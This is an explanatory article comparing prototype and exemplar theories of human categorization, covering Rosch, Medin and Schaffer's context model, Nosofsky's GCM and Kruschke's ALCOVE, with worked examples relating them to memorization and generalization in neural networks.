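# Exemplar and prototype theories of categorization, and what they say about memorization and generalization in neural networks

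## What are prototypes, exemplars, recall and generalization?

Prototype theory and exemplar theory are accounts from cognitive psychology of how people sort things into categories. According to prototype theory, someone who learns the category "bird" forms a summary of what birds are like and compares each new animal with that summary. According to exemplar theory, the person remembers individual birds and compares the new animal with those. The dispute dates from the late 1970s. It is also relevant to machine learning, because neural networks learn categories from examples and sometimes retain a lot of detail about particular ones.

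Recall means giving the stored answer for an item met before, and generalization means answering correctly for items not met before. A learner might store a hundred birds under the label "bird", along with some bats, squirrels and lizards under their own labels, but no wren and no definition of "bird". When shown a wren, it finds that the wren closely resembles many of the stored birds and resembles the bats and squirrels much less, so it answers "bird". The learner has generalized, since the wren was new to it, but it did so only by comparing the wren with its records, which sounds a lot like looking something up.

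### Categories, features and similarity

A category is a set of things that someone treats as equivalent for some purpose. To model how people assign things to categories, psychologists usually represent each thing as a point in a feature space, whose dimensions are features such as size, colour and beak length. Points are further apart the more dissimilar the things are, so two sparrows lie closer together than a sparrow and a bat. The model has parameters for how steeply similarity falls with distance and how much each dimension counts.

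An exemplar is an individual member of a category, stored in memory. A prototype is a summary of the category, usually the average or the most typical combination of its members' features. A prototype model classifies a new item by its similarity to each category's prototype. An exemplar model adds up the item's similarity to all the stored exemplars in each category and compares the totals.

Prototype and exemplar models can give different results. As an artificial example, suppose a learner compares birds only by height and has stored five of them, with heights of 10, 12, 14, 180 and 184 centimetres. Their average height is 80 centimetres. A new animal 80 centimetres tall matches the average exactly but is 66 centimetres from the nearest stored bird. A new animal 182 centimetres tall is 102 centimetres from the average but only 2 from each of the two tallest birds. A model that uses the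 average as its prototype therefore rates the 80-centimetre animal as the better match, while an exemplar model rates the 182-centimetre one higher, provided that similarity drops steeply enough with distance.

Unlike prototypes and exemplars, a rule assigns an item to a category based on a few features, regardless of how closely the item resembles particular instances. The rule "if it has feathers, it is a bird" counts robins and penguins equally as birds, even though they look very different.

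### How definitions gave way to graded categories

Philosophers and psychologists long assumed that categories rest on rules of this sort. A category was defined by a list of features that all its members have and nothing else has, and membership was all or none. Psychologists built this assumption into their experiments, which asked people to discover a definition such as "all red triangles". Ludwig Wittgenstein had already raised a problem for this view in philosophy. He observed that the things people call games seem to have no feature in common, only overlapping similarities like those among members of a family.

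In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues turned this into a research programme. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) chose 20 items from each of six everyday categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), ranging from obvious members such as chair and car to doubtful ones such as telephone and elevator. They had 400 students list the attributes of these items, with a minute and a half for each item. An attribute's score was the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20, and an item's family resemblance was the sum of its attributes' scores.

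Definitions fit the categories poorly. In four of the categories only one attribute held for all 20 members, and in the other two none did. Even a shared attribute might not help define the category, since "you eat it" is true of fruit but also of many things that are not fruit. Family resemblance, however, closely matched people's judgments of how well each item fitted their idea of the category, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Rosch and Mervis also suggested an explanation for why people still feel that a category must have a common essence. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes and the five least typical shared 2, so anyone who thinks of good examples on hearing "vehicle" will find plenty in common.

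With natural categories they could only measure correlations, because their subjects had already learned the categories. So they also made up categories of letter strings and controlled how many elements the strings shared. Strings that shared more elements with the rest of their category, and fewer with the contrasting category, were easier to learn. People also identified them faster afterwards and rated them as more typical.

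Rosch (1978), in *Principles of Categorization*, reviewed findings that people verify statements about typical members faster and that children learn the good examples of a category before the poor ones. People can also say that a penguin is "technically a bird", but it would be strange to say so of a robin. This evidence shows that a bare definition leaves out something that affects how people learn and use categories. It does not quite show that membership itself comes in degrees, because someone can hold that robins and penguins are both fully birds and still find the robin a better example.

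### What a prototype might be, and the exemplar reply

Rosch warned against concluding from these findings that people carry a prototype in their heads. She wrote that "the prototype" is shorthand for judgments about how typical things are, not a theory of how people represent, process or learn categories. She noted that people might make these judgments by storing a set of exemplars and matching new items to them. The data that made prototypes famous were therefore compatible from the start with a learner that stores no summary of a category.

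Theorists who did want a theory of representation had at least two to choose from. In *Theories*, a chapter of his textbook on concepts, Murphy (2002) distinguishes a single best example from a weighted list of features. One ideal dog doesn't show how much dogs vary. A list can give "short hair" a high weight, "long hair" a lower one and "hairless" a very low one. To classify an animal, a person adds the weights of the listed features it has, subtracts for mismatches, and accepts the animal if the total passes some threshold. Being a pet that eats meat and wears a collar adds a little to the total for "dog", but not enough if the animal lacks a dog's shape, head and bark. The feature list is the stronger theory, and Murphy complains that many theorists still assume a single best example when they discuss prototypes.

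In the exemplar view, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer first worked out as a model of concepts in 1978, a person's concept of dogs is something like a few hundred memories of dogs, with no summary of them. In Murphy's example, an Irish terrier in the garden is extremely similar to some remembered dogs, moderately similar to some wolves, and slightly similar to a goat and a pony. Each memory counts toward its category in proportion to its similarity to the terrier, so the person classifies the terrier as a dog.

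The exemplar view can therefore explain typicality without a stored prototype. A German shepherd is like many remembered dogs and unlike most other animals, so evidence for "dog" builds up fast. A chihuahua is less like most dogs and somewhat like rats and guinea pigs, so it seems a less typical dog. Murphy reasonably gives little weight to the objection that people aren't aware of running through old dogs before naming a new one, since they aren't aware of adding up feature weights either. The exemplar view does require the memories to have labels. A person who had seen dozens of German shepherds without learning what they were would get no help from those memories in calling the next one a dog.

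Murphy illustrates the remaining dispute with llamas. Both theories have to allow that after one visit to the zoo, all a person knows about llamas is what they remember of one llama. The theories disagree about whether a person who has seen a few dozen has formed a general description or simply has more remembered llamas to draw on.

### Training and testing a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. In training, the program runs on examples with known answers, measures how far its output is from the right one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced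 the error. It repeats this many times, often on the same examples. Researchers then fix the weights and test the network on examples held back from training. A language model learns in much the same way, but its task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

Training produces a single set of weights shaped by all the examples, and does not store each example separately. A network can still retain a lot about individual examples. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) recounts that researchers assigned random labels to training data and found that large networks could still reach high accuracy on that data. Random labels follow no pattern, so the networks must have retained which label went with which item, and they could only have guessed on new items with random labels. Researchers do not agree on which parts of a network retain this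 information.

A high score on the training examples is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything general, which is why researchers also test it on held-back ones. The gap between the two scores is also a rough measure of memorization, one of several that *Memory Dial* (2026) lists. But because the gap is an average over the whole set, it does not show which examples the network has memorized or what it does with them.

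### What "memorization" can mean

Memorization broadly means retaining information about a particular training example beyond what the general pattern supplies. Researchers have used the word for at least three things: fitting an example, being able to reproduce it, and using it to answer about a different example.

Fitting means that the network gives the right answer for an example because it trained on that example. The last clause matters, since a network may get an ordinary photograph of a chair right whether or not that photograph was in the training set. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) sets out the usual way to isolate the effect, a score known as counterfactual memorization:

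$$\operatorname{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[L(A(S), x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\,[L(A(S'), x)]$$

Here *A* is the training procedure, *S* and *S′* are random subsets of the training data that do and do not contain the example *x*, and *L* is the accuracy of the resulting network on *x*. The first term is the average accuracy on *x* of networks that trained on it, and the second is the average for networks that did not. If these averages are 98% and 95% for the ordinary chair, the score is 0.03, because networks can label it almost as well from the general pattern alone. For a strange object that someone has labelled "chair", the averages might be 98% and 5%, giving a score of 0.93, because networks rarely produce that label unless they trained on the object.

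Reproducing an example is a stricter criterion, applied mostly to language models. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) formally defines a training passage as "extractable" if the model, prompted with the tokens that came just before it and always choosing the most probable next token, reproduces it token for token. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) follows other researchers in calling this "discoverable" memorization, and uses "extractable" for training text that the model will produce in response to at least one prompt of any kind. According to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), larger models reproduce more training text, and memorization increases more than proportionally with repetition, so models seldom memorize passages with few duplicates.

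An example can also affect the network's answers about other things. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes the counterfactual score as self-influence, an example's influence on itself, and distinguishes it from cross-influence, an example's influence on the answer to another. To measure cross-influence directly, one would retrain the network without the example and check whether its answer to some other item changed. Retraining for every example quickly takes too much compute, so researchers use approximations called influence functions to estimate which training examples influenced a given prediction. This influence can count as memorization even when the network never saw the item it is asked about, because the answer depends on what the network learned from one particular example.

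A system can do some of these things without the others. A network that outputs only labels can fit a photograph but cannot reproduce it. A plain lookup table fits and reproduces every item in it but gives no output for any other item. An exemplar model can store the same records as the table, but it also uses them to classify new items, as the learner did with the wren.

Psychologists have had considerable success with exemplar models, which store instances and still answer correctly about new items. A neural network may also use what it has retained of particular training examples to answer about something new. Whether the success of exemplar models justifies calling this generalization depends on how much their answers rely on the stored instances, whether networks use retained examples in a comparable way, and where one draws the line between generalization and recall.

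## Can stored examples alone produce the effects credited to prototypes?

Much of the early evidence that people form prototypes came from experiments with dot patterns. The psychologists Michael Posner and Steven Keele published the best known of these, *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas*, in 1968. Participants have no prior concept of a particular dot pattern, so the experimenter can choose a category's average and leave it out of the training.

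Posner's procedure starts with a prototype, a pattern of nine dots at random positions on a grid. The experimenter makes the members of the category by shifting every dot a random distance in a random direction. Small shifts give low distortions, which still look much like the prototype, and large shifts give high distortions, which can look like a different pattern. Psychologists still use the method. Hu and Nosofsky (2024) used low, medium and high distortions at levels 4, 6 and 7.7 of Posner's scale. Participants learn to sort distortions of several prototypes into categories. They then sort a test set that mixes training patterns with new distortions and with the prototypes, which they have never seen.

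Posner and Keele found that people classified the unseen prototype more easily than control patterns from the same category. People who had trained on more varied patterns also did better with highly distorted new ones. Medin and Schaffer reviewed ten years of such studies in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978) and reported that people classify unseen prototypes almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they trained on, and classify both better than other new patterns.

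Many psychologists concluded that people work out the average of a category and then use it to classify. Posner and Keele were a little more careful. In their abstract (reprinted by Psychology Software Tools), they conclude that people extract information about the prototype from the stored patterns "with very high efficiency", but say it is unclear whether people do this while learning or only when they first see the prototype.

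In *Development of Prototype Abstraction and Exemplar Memorization*, Baetu and Shultz (2010) say a learner shows a prototype effect when it does better on items close to the prototype than on items further away. It shows an exemplar effect when it does better on old items than on new ones, whatever their distance from the prototype. Both definitions concern only performance, so a learner could show a prototype effect without having a prototype.

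### Why stored distortions favour the prototype

An exemplar model stores no prototype, but it still does well on the prototype pattern because that pattern is fairly close to all the stored training patterns. Each training pattern is the prototype plus its own random shifts, so it differs from the prototype by one set of shifts and from any other training pattern by two. A new distortion has its own shifts too, so it is usually further than the prototype from every stored pattern.

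Suppose a learner has stored four distortions of one prototype. Each has a similarity of 0.4 to the prototype and 0.2 to any other distortion, and the patterns stored under other labels add a total of 0.4 for any test pattern. The unseen prototype's summed similarity to its own category is then 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, which is 80% of its total similarity of 2.0. For a new distortion, the sum is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, or 67% of its total. A training pattern matches its own record perfectly, so its sum is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, which is again 80%. The unseen prototype therefore scores the same as the training patterns and higher than the new distortions, as in the experiments, even though the learner has stored only individual examples.

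The tie between the prototype and the training patterns depends on the similarity values chosen. If similarity falls more steeply, to 0.2 between prototype and distortion and 0.05 between two distortions, the summed similarity is 1.15 for the training pattern and only 0.8 for the prototype. Medin and Schaffer accept that their model could put either one ahead, depending on its similarity parameters. This makes the model hard to refute with the prototype effect alone, but a large enough advantage for the prototype would refute it, because the model could not produce one. Some dot-pattern experiments seemed to find such an advantage. Zaki and Nosofsky (2004), in *False prototype enhancement effects in dot pattern categorization*, point out that in those experiments the prototype also differed from the other patterns in some of its properties and in how often it appeared during the test. A pattern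 that appears often during a test might come to seem familiar for that reason alone.

Posner and Keele's result about variety is, if anything, easier to explain with stored instances. A tight cluster of training patterns and a loose one can have the same average, so a learner that stored only the average would gain nothing from the loose one. A learner that stored the patterns themselves would benefit, because a highly distorted new pattern is more likely to resemble one of them if they are varied. Medin and Schaffer use similar reasoning to explain why people classify new dot patterns better after training on more patterns per category, and why the extra patterns help less when they are all alike. A prototype theorist could reasonably reply that people store the spread of a category as well as its average, but then the prototype alone would not explain the result.

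### The context model

Almost any model of categorization predicts good performance on the prototype, so Medin and Schaffer needed a case in which prototype and exemplar models predict different results, and an exemplar model exact enough to make such predictions. They called theirs the context model, because each feature of an item acts as part of the context in which a person remembers the other features. For example, someone who has learned about a blue circle may retrieve that memory less easily when they see a red one.

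In the model, the similarity between two items starts at 1, and each feature on which they differ multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1. The probability of answering "A" is the share of the total similarity that comes from the stored members of A:

$$\operatorname{sim}(i,j)=\prod_k s_k^{\,m_k(i,j)} \qquad\qquad P(A \mid i)=\frac{\sum_{a \in A}\operatorname{sim}(i,a)}{\sum_{a \in A}\operatorname{sim}(i,a)+\sum_{b \in B}\operatorname{sim}(i,b)}$$

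Here *i* is the item to classify, *j* is a stored item, and *m*ₖ is 1 if the two differ on feature *k* and 0 if they match. Each feature has its own *s*ₖ. When *s*ₖ is near 1, a difference on that feature hardly matters, and when it is near 0, that difference alone makes the two items almost completely dissimilar. Paying attention to a feature lowers its *s*ₖ, and forgetting raises it. Nosofsky later derived the same multiplicative rule from distances in a feature space, as *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explains.

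Medin and Schaffer suggest that people may classify a new item by the first memory that comes to mind, without comparing the item with everything they remember. If the item brings back each memory with a probability proportional to its similarity to the item, then the formula's *P*(*A*) is the chance that the first memory belongs to A.

Multiplying similarities gives different results from adding them. Medin and Schaffer give the example of a mannequin, which resembles a human being in many ways, though nobody concludes that it is one. Adding up the points of resemblance would give the mannequin a fairly high score, but with multiplication, one important difference (it isn't alive) can bring the similarity close to zero.

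Multiplication also makes near neighbours count for more. Suppose every feature has the same *s*. An item that differs from one stored exemplar on one feature and from another on three has a total similarity to them of *s* + *s*³. An item that differs from both on two features has a total of 2*s*². Both items have four mismatches, but the first sum is larger by *s*(1 − *s*)², which is positive for any *s* between 0 and 1. With *s* = 0.3, the sums are 0.327 and 0.18. An exemplar model of this kind therefore favours an item with a few very similar neighbours over one that is moderately similar to everything.

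### The 5-4 categories

Medin and Schaffer first tested this with three training items in each category. People's answers to new items followed the context model, but the design had two weaknesses. One member of category B had more features typical of A than of B, so no weighted sum of the features could have sorted the training items correctly, and a prototype theorist might object that these were not proper categories. The prototype model also predicted no difference between the critical items, so only a null result could have supported it.

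They designed their next categories to avoid both problems. Each item has four features, each written as 1 or 0. The digits might stand, in order, for colour (red or green), shape (triangle or circle), size (large or small) and number (one shape on the card or two). Category A has five members, 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111. Category B has four, 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. Psychologists call this the 5-4 structure. No single feature determines membership, but an item belongs to A if at least two of its first, third and fourth digits are 1, and to B otherwise.

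In category A, the more common value of every feature is 1, so the prototype is 1111, which is not among the training items. The prototype of B is 0000, which is a training item. (The members of B split evenly on the second feature, and Medin and Schaffer use 0.) The test compares two members of A, 1110 (two large red triangles) and 1010 (two large red circles). They differ only in the second feature, where 1110 matches the prototype and 1010 does not. Under a prototype model, 1110 should therefore be easier.

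If *s* = 0.3 for every feature, two items have a similarity of 0.3 if they differ on one feature, 0.09 on two, 0.027 on three and 0.0081 on all four. For 1110, the stored members of A contribute 1 for the item itself, 0.3 for 1010 and 0.09 for each of the other three, for a total of 1.57. The members of B contribute 0.3 each for 1100 and 0110, 0.027 for 0000 and 0.0081 for 0001, for a total of about 0.635. The probability of answering "A" is therefore 1.57/2.205, or 0.71.

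For 1010, the members of A contribute 1 for the item itself, 0.3 each for 1110 and 1011, and 0.027 each for 1101 and 0111, a total of 1.654. The members of B contribute only 0.297, because each differs from 1010 on at least two features. The probability of assigning 1010 to A is therefore 1.654/1.951, or 0.85. The exemplar model predicts that 1010 is easier to classify than 1110, even though 1010 is further from the prototype, because two of 1110's closest neighbours belong to B.

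A prototype model with the same similarity rule compares each item only with 1111 and 0000. For 1110, the similarities are 0.3 and 0.027, which gives a 0.92 probability of choosing A. For 1010, both similarities are 0.09, so the probability is 0.50. Other parameter values would change the size of this gap, and the probabilities would be equal if people paid no attention to the second feature. But no parameter values make the probability higher for 1010 than for 1110. The same is true of any model that adds up separate evidence from each feature, provided that a 1 on the second feature counts as evidence for A.

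### Which order people showed

Medin and Schaffer tested the 5-4 structure on 32 people who saw cards showing geometric shapes and another 32 who saw simple drawings of faces that varied in nose length, mouth height, eye height and the distance between the eyes. People classified the nine training items one at a time, with feedback, until they made no errors in a round or reached a limit of 16 rounds for the shapes and 32 for the faces. The table gives the average number of errors per person on each item during training, next to the probability of a correct answer under each model with *s* = 0.3.

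| Item | Category | Exemplar model | Prototype model | Errors, shapes | Errors, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 | A | 0.90 | 0.92 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 0000 | B | 0.88 | 0.99 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 1010 | A | 0.85 | 0.50 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 0001 | B | 0.82 | 0.92 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| 1101 | A | 0.74 | 0.92 | 4.8 | 11.9 |
| 0111 | A | 0.74 | 0.92 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| 1110 | A | 0.71 | 0.92 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| 1100 | B | 0.62 | 0.50 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
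| 0110 | B | 0.62 | 0.50 | 5.2 | 12.9 |

People made fewer errors on 1010 than on 1110 in both experiments, as the exemplar model predicts. With the same *s* for every feature, the model comes close to the right order for all nine items with the shapes. It does less well for the faces, where people made far fewer errors on 1110 than on 1101 or 0111, probably because they did not attend equally to all the features. When Medin and Schaffer gave each feature its own value, the context model's ranking of the errors correlated with the actual ranking at 0.99 for the shapes and 0.95 for the faces. A general model that adds up evidence from separate features, with weights also fitted to the data, reached 0.81 and 0.88.

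The difference between the two crucial items was statistically reliable for the shapes, but for the faces it was reliable only among the 14 people who mastered the task. Those 14 later practised the same faces under instructions to answer quickly, and all were faster on 1010 than on 1110.

A final test without feedback, which included the seven items that people had not seen in training, was less decisive. In the experiment with shapes, people put 1010 in category A 88% of the time and 1110 78% of the time, but this difference was not reliable. With faces, they put each in category A 97% of the time. The two models' fits to the whole test were also close. Rank correlations were 0.81 for the context model and 0.79 for its rival on the shapes, and 0.92 and 0.89 on the faces. The evidence for exemplars in these two experiments therefore comes mainly from which items people found hard to learn.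 Lee's *What Neural Networks Put Second* recounts how psychologists went on to argue for decades over what data from the 5-4 categories show.

The final test also showed a prototype effect. People had never seen 1111, yet they put it in category A 94% of the time with shapes and 98% with faces, more often than any of the five trained members. With *s* = 0.3, the exemplar model gives 1111 a 0.86 probability of being put in A, higher than for four of the five trained members, because 1111 differs from four of them on just one feature and from every member of B on at least two. With Medin and Schaffer's fitted values, the probability is 0.93 for shapes and 0.95 for faces.

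In the same experiments, people did very well on the unseen prototype and had more trouble learning an item close to it than one further away. A prototype model accounts for only the first result, while the context model accounts for both without storing a prototype. Because both models predict good performance on an unseen prototype, that performance does not show whether the learner stored one.

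### Recognition, and other kinds of summary

People in these experiments were poor at telling which items they had seen before. With the shapes, they called 99% of the training items old, but also 87% of the new ones, and nobody ever correctly called 1111 new. With the faces, they called 82% of the training items and 79% of the new ones old. This seems to be a problem for a theory that people classify by remembering particular items.

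Medin and Schaffer reply that recognition may also depend on how easily an item brings similar memories to mind. If so, a new item with many close neighbours in memory should feel old. They tested this in another experiment with geometric shapes. People correctly called a new item new 38% of the time if it had two close neighbours among the training items, 28% if it had three and 24% if it had four. Poor recognition is therefore compatible with the use of stored instances, though the stored records need not be complete or accurate. Medin and Schaffer say that someone testing a hypothesis about colour, for example, may store very little about shape.

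The results for 1010 and 1110 are also consistent with summaries other than a prototype. A learner could store no individual items and instead count how often pairs of feature values occur together in each category. In the 5-4 structure, the first two values of 1010 (a 1 and then a 0) occur together twice in A and never in B, while those of 1110 (two 1s) occur together twice in A and once in B. This learner therefore also has reason to find 1010 easier. Medin and Schaffer acknowledge that most of the predictions they tested also follow from models of this type.

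They prefer the context model partly because it is simpler. A learner that counted every combination of four features would have to update 15 counters for each item: four for single features, six for pairs, four for triples and one for the whole item. It would probably also need some memory of particular items, since people generally did better on old items than on new ones. Neither point rules out counting. The learning data are evidence against a narrower idea, that people judge each feature separately and add up the results, as they would if they compared each item with a simple prototype.

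## How much abstraction is hidden in an exemplar model's measure of similarity?

The context model's answers depend on its feature weights as well as its stored exemplars, and Medin and Schaffer adjusted those weights to fit people's errors. Wills's *Models of Categorization* divides models of this kind into five components: how they represent the input, how they distribute attention, what they store, how they turn this into evidence for a category, and how they choose a response. Prototype and exemplar theorists disagree mainly about what is stored. A model that stores only exemplars may still have learned something general in one of the other components.

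### The generalized context model

In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended the context model to features that vary continuously, such as size or angle. His generalized context model (GCM) stores each exemplar as a point in a feature space. To classify an item *i*, it first measures the distance from *i* to every stored exemplar *j*, then converts each distance into a similarity, and finally compares the summed similarities:

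$$d_{ij}=\Big(\sum_k w_k\,|x_{ik}-x_{jk}|^{r}\Big)^{1/r} \qquad\qquad s_{ij}=e^{-c\,d_{ij}}$$

$$P(A\mid i)=\frac{\big(\sum_{a\in A}s_{ia}\big)^{\gamma}}{\big(\sum_{a\in A}s_{ia}\big)^{\gamma}+\big(\sum_{b\in B}s_{ib}\big)^{\gamma}}$$

Here *x*ᵢₖ is the item's value on dimension *k*, and *w*ₖ is that dimension's attention weight. The weights add up to 1, so more attention to one dimension means less for the others. This kind of attention is different from the attention mechanism of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

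The exponent *r* sets the type of distance. With *r* = 1, the model adds up the differences on each dimension, which psychologists call city-block distance. This suits dimensions that people can easily attend to one at a time, such as the size and shape of a figure. With *r* = 2, the model uses straight-line distance, which suits dimensions that people tend to perceive together, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour.

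The sensitivity, *c*, sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Nosofsky took the exponential curve from Roger Shepard, who found it in many sets of data on how far people and animals extend a learned response to new stimuli. Nosofsky's 1986 work pointed to a somewhat different curve. In a later reply, Nosofsky (1988) welcomed a proposal that might reconcile the two curves. It treats each remembered exemplar as a spread of points, and so as a small collection of experiences, because the same thing looks slightly different from one moment to the next.

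Modellers added the last parameter, γ, after 1986. With γ = 1, the choice rule is the same as the context model's. A higher γ makes the model choose the leading category more consistently.

For features with only two values and city-block distance, the GCM reduces to the context model, because adding distances inside an exponential multiplies the similarities. Each feature's *s*ₖ in the context model equals e^(−*cw*ₖ). For example, the value of 0.3 used for all four features of the 5-4 categories corresponds to equal attention weights of 0.25 and a sensitivity of about 4.8.

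The model also needs a position for each item in the feature space. To find these positions, Nosofsky had people learn a separate name for every item and counted how often they confused one item with another. Multidimensional scaling, a statistical procedure, then places items that people often confuse close together. *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization* applied this method to 16 items and used the resulting map to predict how people sorted the same items in four categorization tasks. The predictions were accurate, but they required assuming that people's attention weights changed from one task to the next.

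### The same memories with different attention weights

Suppose a learner has stored three items with two features each: (0,0) and (0,1) in category A, and (1,1) in category B. The transfer item, (1,0), shares its second feature with one member of A and its first with the member of B. The table gives the GCM's results for three ways of dividing attention, with city-block distance, *c* = 4 and γ = 1.

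| Attention to first and second feature | Similarity to (0,0), in A | Similarity to (0,1), in A | Similarity to (1,1), in B | Probability of answering B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.018 | 0.135 | 0.47 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

If a learner weights both features equally, (1,0) is as close to one member of A as to the member of B, and the more distant member of A makes A slightly more likely. If a learner puts all its attention on the first feature, (1,0) looks identical to (1,1), so the learner almost always answers B. In effect, this second learner follows the rule "if the first feature is 1, the item is a B". The abstraction is in its attention weights, since it has stored the same three records as the first learner and the rule is not among them.

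The training items show that the third set of weights is a poor choice. A learner that ignores the first feature can't tell (0,1) from (1,1), so it gets each right only about half the time. The training items are much less useful for choosing between the other two sets of weights. The model classifies the training items correctly with probabilities of 0.87 to 0.98 under equal weights and 0.96 to 0.99 under the rule-like weights. Two learners could therefore have the same memories and do almost equally well on everything they had studied, yet disagree about a new item.

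### How sensitivity changes the model

If *c* is 0, distance makes no difference and every stored item has a similarity of 1 to any item. In the example, the probability of answering B is then 1/3 for any item, because one of the three stored items is a B. The probability of each answer depends only on how common that category was among the stored items.

At the other extreme, when *c* is very large, an old item resembles only its own record, so the model recalls the stored label, as a lookup table would. A new item's similarity to every record is close to 0, but the GCM compares the categories' summed similarities by their ratio, which can still be large. If the attention weights in the example are 0.6 and 0.4, the new item (1,0) is slightly closer to the B than to the nearest A. The probability of answering B rises from 0.65 with *c* = 4 to over 0.999 with *c* = 40, although the item's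 similarity to the B is then only about one ten-millionth. The model has become a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest stored item no matter how far away it is. To act as a true lookup table, it would need an additional rule, such as guessing when every similarity is below some minimum.

Between these extremes, sensitivity also affects whether the model gives a higher score to items close to a few exemplars or to items near the middle of the category. Take the five birds from the earlier example, with heights of 10, 12, 14, 180 and 184 centimetres. If *c* is 0.1 per centimetre, an animal of their average height, 80 centimetres, has a summed similarity to them of 0.003, and an animal 182 centimetres tall has one of 1.64. If *c* is 0.001, the sums are 4.61 and 4.53, so the animal of average height is now the better match. When similarity falls this slowly with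 distance, all five birds count almost equally, and an item's summed similarity depends mainly on its average distance from them.

A difference as small as 4.61 to 4.53 would normally have little effect on the model's choices, but a high γ can magnify it. An exemplar model with low sensitivity and high γ can therefore behave much like a prototype model. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda raised a similar objection, arguing that γ makes the GCM unnecessarily complex and allows it to imitate a prototype model. Myung, Pitt and Navarro (2007) evaluate their objection in *Does response scaling cause the generalized context model to mimic a prototype model?* Navarro, in *On the Interaction Between Exemplar-Based Concepts and a Response Scaling Process*, shows that γ can be interpreted as part of the decision, as part of the similarity between an item and a category, or as part of the structure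 of what the learner represents. On the last interpretation, a good fit with a high γ is weaker evidence that people store plain exemplars.

### Six ways to divide eight figures

Evidence that attention matters came long before the GCM. In 1961 Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins had people learn to divide eight figures into two groups of four. The figures differed in three features with two values each, such as size (large or small), colour (red or blue) and shape (square or circle). There are 70 ways to choose four figures out of eight, but many differ only by swapping features or the two values of a feature, which leaves six basic types.

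In type I, one feature decides the category, so all the red figures might go together. Type II depends on a combination of two features. Large red and small blue figures might be in one category, and large blue and small red figures in the other, so neither size nor colour helps alone and shape is irrelevant. Types III, IV and V require all three features but are partly regular. In type IV, for example, a figure belongs to a category if it has at least two of that category's three typical features. In type VI, changing any one feature changes the category, and people more or less have to memorize all eight figures.

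People learned type I fastest, then type II, then types III to V, which were about equally hard, and type VI last. Shepard and his colleagues compared this with what would happen if people simply memorized a label for each figure. Mistakes in categorization should then come from confusing two figures that have different labels, so they could be predicted from the mistakes people make when learning a different name for each of the eight figures. These predictions were poor, but they were better in a later study by Shepard and Jih-Jie Chang, which used stimuli whose dimensions are harder to attend to separately.

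A calculation with the exemplar model shows why attention could make the difference. Assume the learner has stored all eight figures and that a difference on any one feature multiplies similarity by 0.3. The first column of numbers gives the average probability of a correct answer when attention is equal across features. The second gives the average when sensitivity is the same but attention is divided equally among only the features the learner needs.

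| Type | Features needed | Equal attention | Attention only to needed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| II | 2 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| III | 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| IV | 3 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| V | 3 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| VI | 3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

If the learner attends equally to every feature, type II should be the second hardest, because only one of each figure's three closest neighbours is in its category. If the learner ignores the irrelevant feature, type II becomes the second easiest, which matches what Shepard and his colleagues found in people. People's performance on type II therefore fits an exemplar model only if the learner has worked out which features matter. Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues argued in 2013 for revising the human ranking, after finding that type II is easier than type IV only under certain learning conditions.

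### How ALCOVE learns what to attend to

The GCM does not explain how people arrive at their attention weights. Researchers usually estimate them afterwards from people's answers. John Kruschke's ALCOVE, whose full version appeared in 1992, learns the weights during training. In *ALCOVE*, Kruschke describes the model as combining exemplar-based representation with error-driven learning.

ALCOVE is a small neural network with an input unit for each dimension, a middle unit for each exemplar and an output unit for each category. The more similar an exemplar is to the current item, the more active its unit becomes, with similarity calculated much as in the GCM. The unit passes this activity to the outputs through association weights, which can be positive or negative. Training adjusts both the association weights and the attention weights.

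The three-item example shows how this moves attention. For simplicity, suppose the network has a single output, which should be +1 for A and −1 for B, and that the association weights have so far reached +0.5 for each A exemplar and −0.5 for each B. The next input is (0,1), an A, and both features get equal attention. The exemplar for (0,1) contributes 0.5. The other A, (0,0), adds 0.07, and the B, (1,1), subtracts 0.07, so the output is 0.5 when it should be 1.

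The record that interferes differs from (0,1) on the first feature, so more attention to that feature would weaken the interference. The record that helps differs from (0,1) on the second feature, so more attention to that one would weaken the help. The network therefore increases the attention weight of the first feature and reduces that of the second. The other two training items also shift attention towards the first feature, and over many trials the network moves from the first row of the earlier table towards the second. It still stores every item, but its attention weights come to reflect a regularity across all of them.

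People's learning curves give this account some support. When Nosofsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with the six types and recorded people's progress block by block, ALCOVE fitted the curves better overall than three other models did.

ALCOVE can also memorize in a way the basic GCM can't, because each exemplar has its own adjustable association weights. Frank Jäkel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Felix Wichmann pointed out in 2008 that these weights can override similarity altogether. Suppose two items have a similarity of 0.99 but opposite labels. With association weights of 100 and −100, the output is 100 − 99 = 1 for the first item and 99 − 100 = −1 for the second, so both are labeled correctly. The network can fit any labels for distinct items this way, including random ones.

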